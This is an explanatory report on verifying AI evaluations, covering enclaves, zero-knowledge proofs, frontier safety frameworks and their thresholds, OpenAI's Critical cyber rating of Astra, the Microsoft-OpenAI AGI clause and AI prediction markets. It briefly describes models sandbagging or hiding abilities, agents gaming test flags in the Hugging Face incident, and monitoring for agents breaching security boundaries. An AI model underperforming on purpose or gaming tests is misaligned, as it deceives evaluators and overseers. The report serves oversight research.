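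Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight GPUs. The enclaves added about 7% to the running time in normal use. They added 33–38% when evaluators also recorded the model's internal activity, because the recording tool made the processor and GPUs exchange far more messages, all of which they had to encrypt. The figures come from Tinfoil, which sells the service that Pour Demain used. Even if the true slowdown is twice as large, speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse.

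### Tests where both sides keep their secrets

Evaluators who send questions through a developer's usual service have to trust the developer not to keep them. Leaked questions can contaminate later training data, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could also use them to train its model to underperform. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but few developers will hand over their weights.

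An enclave can keep both the model and the test data secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

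In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies the model as a version of Gemini Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it on unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, which cover subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

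Each side also has to run the other's code, which could secretly copy data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side show its code with the confidential parts blacked out. Software would then check that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. In the pilot, this would have required rewriting too much of Google's code, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it could not inspect everything.

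Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge other weaknesses. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave should be safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, but Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so the evaluators relied partly on the company they were hiding their questions from. A repeat on another company's cloud, with an independent service checking the attestation, would be more convincing.

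AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the answers. The enclave could therefore attest to which answers the model gave, but readers have to trust that AVERI graded them correctly.

Outsiders can't judge a test whose questions are secret. The evaluator could publish the questions once it stops using them. Anyone could then compute their fingerprint, compare it with the one recorded before the test, and see which questions the model was given.

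### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Roughly, the prover turns each step of the calculation into equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random questions about them. If any step was wrong, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The person checking doesn't have to repeat the calculation or trust a chip maker.

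South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, first showed that this could work for evaluations of many kinds of model. Their language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that rate, a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days unless several computers shared the work.

Researchers have since made these proofs much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than 100,000 times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a still larger model.

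| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 1 second for 111 tokens, in large batches | Yes |

Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents each, so proving a test of 500 questions, at 4,096 tokens per question, would cost about $32 and take 13 hours. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model alone, but $32 is little to spend on a test that might decide a release. However, Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the current version of Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

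FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a given text, and doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words. Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because rounding errors in the original's arithmetic vary with the hardware and software. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. A developer that wanted the proof to apply to its product would have to offer customers the whole-number version.

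*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to remove that restriction by proving responses from models as companies normally run them, including any hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning the customer paid for. Checking each proof takes about 10 milliseconds.

Checking only part of the calculation is much faster than proving all of it, but a single check can miss an error elsewhere. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. The new method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals one path through it for checking.

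Developers can also wait for a challenge before they prove anything. South and colleagues suggest that a company answer customers immediately and produce a proof later if somebody asks for one. If a company secretly used a different model for 5% of requests, 100 random challenges would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The company would have to save what it needed for a proof each time, since it couldn't know which answers people would challenge.

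Enclaves are still the more practical choice for long tests of AI agents. Solberg's longest run was 16,384 tokens, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were millions of tokens long. The cost per token also rises with length.

### What a valid signature leaves open

South and colleagues concede that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. An enclave signs the score whether the quiz was easy or hard. Enclaves also can't verify some of the most informative tests, such as Anthropic's trial with novices, because no chip can confirm that the participants tried hard or that the graders were fair.

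Attestation can establish which prompts, tools and time limits the evaluator used. If the evaluator publishes them, a critic can spot weak elicitation. But the signature can't show that better methods would also have failed, or that the model performed as well as it could. A model that hides an ability still has a valid fingerprint, and an enclave would correctly sign its misleadingly low score.

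An enclave can also certify a score obtained by cheating. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident had submitted the flags they generated without solving the tasks, an enclave would have certified that the agreed program marked those flags correct. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop automatically if a model tampered with the test software, but these agents could have got full marks without changing the software.

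The model customers use also comes with the company's instructions, connections to tools and a setting for how long it may reason, and any of these can make it more capable than it was in the test. The developer could include them all in the fingerprint, but it would then need a new fingerprint every time it edited an instruction, so a commitment would have to specify which changes require a new test. Further training changes the weights, so a customer who trains the model on specialised data ends up with one that nobody has tested. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can skip the check.

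Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break enclave hardware, and an enclave's signature is trustworthy only while the chip's secret key is safe.

### Fraud, rivals and states

Even so, attestation would prevent several of the easiest ways to mislead people about a model. A developer could no longer test one model and release another, drop questions after seeing the answers, or alter the score. If the log were complete and the questions secret, the developer also couldn't run the test many times and report only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues add that attestation also catches honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

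This would also make penalties more effective. A company can easily pass off weak elicitation as an honest mistake, which California's SB 53 excuses. It would have much more trouble explaining why it vouched for a released model whose fingerprint differed from the tested model's, when checking would have taken minutes.

The benefit could be greatest for competitors who would never show each other their weights. Two companies or two governments could agree on a test, each run it on its own model in an enclave, and reveal only the scores. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away. It also warned that current chips might not withstand a determined attacker, so states might need new ones.

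States would have to agree on whose chips to trust. The leading makers are American, and China might reasonably doubt an attestation that depends on a key from an American factory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the result from the maker it trusts. But every extra chip holds a copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this trade-off, so they are worth improving even while enclaves are faster.

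A state could also submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that the chips used for training should prove that developers ran particular tests at regular intervals during the model's development. Inspectors would then see its abilities grow, provided they knew about every large cluster of chips that could train a model.

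## What safety frameworks do when a score nears a threshold

An enclave can prove which test produced a score, but people still have to decide what the developer must do in response. That decision is hardest when the score is close to the threshold or the test itself is in doubt, as has often happened since 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on such results and have published enough for outsiders to compare what they promised with what they did.

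### Writing a trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A developer can promise to act once someone shows that a model is over the threshold, or to act unless someone shows that it is under. Suppose proof means 95% confidence, and testers see a 30% chance that a model is over. The developer would then need safeguards under the second promise but not under the first. The same is true for any estimate between 5% and 95%.

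A few companies, such as xAI and Magic, set the threshold as a benchmark score, but most describe it in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Threshold | Wording, in short | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | How many novices, and how much help |
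| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks through unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | How many systems, and how hardened |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What counts as a generation |
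| Anthropic, AI research | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | How to measure progress |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework's wording on biology could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. A model might reach the lower figure years before the higher one.

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold includes a numerical condition, but it takes effect late. If AI progressed at five times the 2024 rate for three months, OpenAI would have gained 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition applied. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner but is easier to dispute.

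OpenAI also sets a number for each automated test, which it calls an indicative threshold. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives these results for the four tests of High capability in biology:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
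| Practical know-how behind biological weapons | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The framework has no rule for how many tests a model must pass, so Astra would qualify if one were enough but not if all four were required. The thresholds also come from experts' scores on the same questions, which are only loosely related to how much a novice could do with the model's help.

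OpenAI can change these numbers without amending the framework. For Critical capability in biology, it replaced two older tests with three new ones and set preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the methods and thresholds again. Astra was far below the thresholds on the retired tests as well, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% on one of them, so there is no sign that the switch kept it from being rated Critical. But outsiders have to compare system cards as well as versions of the framework to find out whether OpenAI has moved a threshold.

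In OpenAI's framework, a trigger leads to a decision about whether to act, not to an automatic action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group. The people who make these decisions can also amend the framework through the same process, which ordinarily doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

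### Anthropic turns on ASL-3

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

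In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The result of the trial with novices had been too close to the threshold to settle the question, so Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe.

Giving the model the stricter treatment when in doubt was the right choice for biological weapons, and it was also affordable. Anthropic had already specified the safeguards, which included classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it later wrote that it had been able to introduce them at reasonable cost. A developer can easily make this choice if the stricter treatment exists and the product can still go on sale.

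Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard in the same month. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and any company would find it very hard to defend itself against its own skilled staff. Still, Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came due, so it should expect people to ask whether it could have met the earlier version.

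### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research

Nine months later, Anthropic had a similar doubt about a different threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For a model over this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that this determination was uncomfortably subjective.

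Anthropic supplemented that determination with a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, published at the same time. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

Anthropic's promise to write sabotage reports has a better trigger than the threshold does. It is much easier to judge whether a new model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 than whether it could replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic has no commercial reason to deny that its new model is better. The weakness is that Anthropic itself chose to substitute a sabotage report for an affirmative case. The report covers some of the same ground, but it let Anthropic avoid saying that the model had crossed the threshold.

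A doubt about biology was enough for Anthropic to bring in ASL-3, but a doubt about AI research was not enough here. Anthropic would presumably say that it was still confident enough, though only just, to make a rule-out finding. Outsiders can't check how close the call was, because it rested more on judgement than on a score. The old rule was not tested again, because Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

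### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic had hoped to introduce the safeguards itself when a model crossed a threshold, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says this mostly failed because the thresholds were much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected.

Anthropic calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity" and uses biology as the example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Anthropic could take precautions based on that evidence, but it couldn't expect the evidence to convince a competitor or a government.

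Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a RAND report, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding measures are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals in its Roadmap, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

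Anthropic is no longer required to have the matching safeguards when a model is over a high threshold. Instead, it has to describe the gap between its safeguards and its own recommendations in a Risk Report every three to six months. Readers can see the gap, but Anthropic decides how quickly to close it.

Anthropic amended the new policy three times in its first thirteen weeks. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic said this could be read as doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and that it had always meant the overall rate.

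The difference could be large. If half of AI progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power, AI that doubled the researchers' output would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The model would then be over the threshold if it applies to researchers' productivity, but well under it if it applies to overall progress. Anthropic says the amendment did not significantly change the policy, but it raised the threshold for anyone who had read it as being about productivity.

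The same version clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews, so not every amendment loosened the rules. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger Anthropic had in mind.

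Developers need to be able to correct a badly worded threshold, just as Malawi's insurer needed to correct its assumption about maize. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each amendment, which makes the changes easy to find. It would be stricter to apply new wording only to models whose testing had not yet begun, so that nobody could adjust a model's threshold after seeing its score.

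### Astra, from the first doubt to release

OpenAI had a harder case in August 2026, because it involved Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

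OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI had already stopped some work for another reason. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet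 the new rules. The monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. She also writes that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's post that day said only that it might be Critical. The difference matters because the framework's strictest duty applies to models that have reached that level.

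Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI was responsible for this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that, at the end of July, the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that each subject had its own leader. That could work well, but it would make it harder for an outsider to tell who had weighed the evidence on Astra as a whole.

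The first evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination, because attacks on old flaws could be in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

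OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

A test with 20 items can't give a precise score. If a model succeeded on 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. But precision mattered less here than for most capability scores, because the threshold is partly about finding unknown flaws, and Astra had just done so.

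OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

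Irregular, an outside security company, found less capability. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because the targets or the time allowed were different. A developer that wanted to stay below Critical could have pointed to Irregular's results and to the word "many" in the threshold, since the experts had tested only one browser and one operating system.

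On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same post, it declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. When testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended further layers of monitoring to catch the requests Astra did not refuse, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

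### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has several pages on what the High standard might involve, but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

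| The framework in April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that did not meet its new controls, and continued smaller-scale training |
| Apply safeguards during development to models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring from August, before the formal determination |
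| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Announced a rewrite in August, then declared Astra Critical without having published one |
| Deploy only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Leadership decided that they did, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |

Whether OpenAI complied with the duty to halt depends on how one reads it. A strict reader would expect OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had written down a Critical standard, and OpenAI stopped only some of that work. But the duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that determination until 1 September. By then it had specified stronger controls, which it could say ended the duty, so on this reading the halt was never in force.

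The framework allows that reading because it does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, get outside approval for it, or make the determination by a set date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the framework in 2025 for not specifying the response to Critical. It also objected to the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which would be a suitable goal at any capability level and does not define how much protection is enough.

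OpenAI had not finished rewriting its safety rules when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the second model it has rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on the planned rewrite after a briefing on 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

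### Did the trigger work?

OpenAI can fairly claim that its trigger worked even though the company was uncertain. OpenAI announced its doubt within a day, restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before the formal determination, and switched to a better test when it did not trust a perfect score. It then applied a demanding threshold generously. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range test later supported the rating.

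A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that OpenAI measured the model, judged the result, wrote the new safeguards and decided they were sufficient. It made the formal determination only when it was ready to release the model. Nobody else could have required it to do so earlier or to pause the training run for longer.

Both accounts are accurate, but the sceptic's matters more to anyone who has to rely on the framework next time. OpenAI behaved better than a lenient reading of its framework required, but the framework would have done little to stop less careful managers from classifying Astra as High based on Irregular's evidence and releasing it in August.

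Astra was also a fairly mild test, because only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI lost some time and a lot of computing power, but it could see how to build the safeguards, as could Anthropic with ASL-3. When Anthropic expected the next set of safeguards to require a pause of perhaps several years, it rewrote the policy before a model reached the threshold. The record so far suggests that voluntary triggers hold when the developer can see how to build the safeguards, but it includes no case of one holding otherwise.

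### Automatic triggers and judgement

One remedy would be to have a score trigger the safeguards automatically, rather than leave the decision to the developer's managers. In Astra's case, the outcome would have depended on the choice of test. A rule that took effect at 95% on ExploitBench would have triggered the safeguards, though OpenAI believed contamination had inflated that score. They would not have been triggered under a rule based on Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

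An automatic trigger still requires judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they choose the test and the cut-off. The advantage is that nobody knows then which product the rule will delay. The disadvantage is that tests go out of date. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for High cyber capability because they had become too easy. Nearly every new frontier model would trigger a rule that still relied on them.

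When a score nears a threshold, a developer may as well stop measuring and assume that every new model is over it. OpenAI moved in this direction in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). This default can't miss a dangerous model, and false alarms add little burden once the safeguards are a normal part of every release. The same default would be far more burdensome at a level where the developer is required to stop development.

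Judgement can correct a misleading score, but it takes time, and what the developer does in the meantime can matter more than the final answer. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a determination. Anthropic's laboratory trial took so long that its results covered models that were no longer the best.

A sensible compromise is for a high score to bring in temporary safeguards automatically, which people can then lift if they publish their reasons. Suppose temporary safeguards cost $1 million a day and an assessment takes 25 days, for a total of $25 million. Testers see a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold. OpenAI defines severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars, so take $200 billion. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth their cost when

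0.3 × *q* × $200 billion > $25 million

where *q* is the chance that an unprotected model over the threshold causes such harm during those 25 days. The condition holds if *q* is above about 1 in 2,400. For most false alarms, a month of precautions is cheap by comparison.

OpenAI already uses a small version of this rule. When its monitoring system reports that an agent has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A capability threshold could work the same way, with a deadline of weeks instead of minutes. A developer that had not ruled out Critical by the deadline would have to treat the model as Critical.

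False alarms make people less willing to carry out such a rule. If the monitoring system produced ten such alerts a day and staff could clear 99% of them in time, they would have to pause work about once every ten days. If they could clear only 90%, they would have to pause about once a day and would soon want to raise the alert threshold. Investing in fast, reliable follow-up tests therefore helps keep a strict trigger in force.

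### When a rival does not comply

Frameworks also let developers relax a commitment in response to what others do. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

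The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor. To justify its rewrite, Anthropic argued more broadly that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace.

This can be true, but every developer can say it about the others. Suppose one company's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and everyone else's rate 8. A clause like OpenAI's would let all the others drop to just above 3 if each judged that this made little difference. Each might be right about its own contribution, but together they would remove most of the protection. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the least careful company's safeguards still determine how far the others can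 drop.

The duty to announce any relaxation is the most useful part of the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause for that reason but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for Astra.

The clause also makes OpenAI's duty depend on a second measurement, which is harder than the first. To use the clause properly, OpenAI would have to establish what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor's safeguards work. It can test a released model, but it can't see how the competitor monitors that model, and it would gain commercially from concluding that the competitor was careless. If frameworks include such clauses, an outside body should decide whether the condition applies, since both companies have an interest in the answer.

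## Contracts and markets that pay out on measured AI capability

For years, some of the rights Microsoft and OpenAI held against each other depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They changed how this would be decided several times, at one point agreeing to leave it to an outside body. In April 2026 they appear to have dropped the arrangement.

### The AGI clause

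Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Fortune (2025) puts its total investment by October 2025 at more than $13 billion. In return it got a licence to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

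OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board could decide when a system met that definition. OpenAI stood to gain by finding that a system was above the threshold, whereas a developer under a safety framework gains by finding that its model is below it. The definition was vague enough to support either finding, since it doesn't specify which work counts or how to compare a model with a person.

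In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI's systems also had to be able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test probably protected Microsoft for years.

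Profit is easier to check than general intelligence. But a fairly ordinary model might pass the financial test if it had enough paying customers, and a highly capable one would earn nothing directly if OpenAI used it only for its own research. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, the systems also needed only the "ability" to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

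The October 2025 agreement addressed the conflict of interest. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Several rights depended on the panel's finding:

| Right | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
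| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | At AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

Much of Microsoft's position no longer depended on the panel, because its licence now covered models built after AGI. Still, if the revenue share were 20% and OpenAI's sales were $40 billion a year, verification by the panel one year earlier would save OpenAI $8 billion. The panel also had no announced power to start an inquiry, so OpenAI controlled the timing. That was tolerable because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, but in a safety commitment, a panel that had to wait for the developer's declaration might never meet.

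In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft keeps its licence, which is no longer exclusive, through 2032.

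Willison interprets the words about technology progress as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's access to research methods. The provision on that access depended on the panel, and it could in principle survive in the unpublished contract.

Each version fixed a weakness in the one before. The profit test made the definition less vague, and the panel took the final decision away from an interested party. The 2026 terms use dates and a payment limit, which don't require an oracle. Dates work for dividing revenue between two companies because if the dates are a few years off, one company only loses money, but a safeguard against biological weapons that started on a fixed date could take effect after the danger had already arrived.

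### Betting on the best model

Many people bet smaller sums on AI capability through prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay if a stated event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi both run markets on who will have the best AI model on a given date. Both settle these markets using Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between two anonymous answers.

Polymarket uses UMA, the optimistic oracle that settled its market on the Ukrainian minerals deal. UMA has an easier job here, since anyone can look at the leaderboard at the stated time. The rules leave little room for interpretation, as DeFi Rate shows for the markets that end on 31 December 2026:

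| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles on | Named models | Companies |
| Time of the check | 10 a.m. in New York | Noon in New York |
| Column | Rank (UB), which can put several models in first place when the gap between them may be noise | Rank |
| If models tie | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order of the companies |

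These details can change who gets paid. Suppose a trader bets on Google's model at Polymarket and against it at Kalshi, expecting one bet to cover the other. If Google leads at 10 a.m. but not at noon, the trader loses both bets.

The display setting can also change which model wins. People tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so Arena has a setting called style control, which estimates how much of a model's score comes from such features and subtracts it. Say model A has 1,500 points and model B has 1,495, but A's longer answers account for 12 of its points and B's for none. A wins by 5 points with style control off, but the same votes make B win by 7 with it on, because A's score drops to 1,488.

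Both December 2026 markets use the table without style control. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* quotes the rules of a 2025 Polymarket contract that used the table with style control. The two settings measure different things, and neither is obviously the right measure of the "best" model. A contract has to specify which setting it uses because Arena could change its default before the contract ends.

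Even careful rules leave gaps. If Arena is offline at the time of the check, Polymarket waits for it to return. If Arena shuts down permanently, DeFi Rate says the market pays out on "Other", while the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* refer to another, unnamed source. A trader holding Google contracts would lose under the first version but could still be paid under the second.

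Insiders can also exploit these markets. An employee who knows that a strong model will come out on 30 December can bet on it. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lists rules that ban trading by the leaderboard's employees and by anyone with important information that isn't public. These rules are hard to enforce against someone who trades through a friend.

### Rigging the votes

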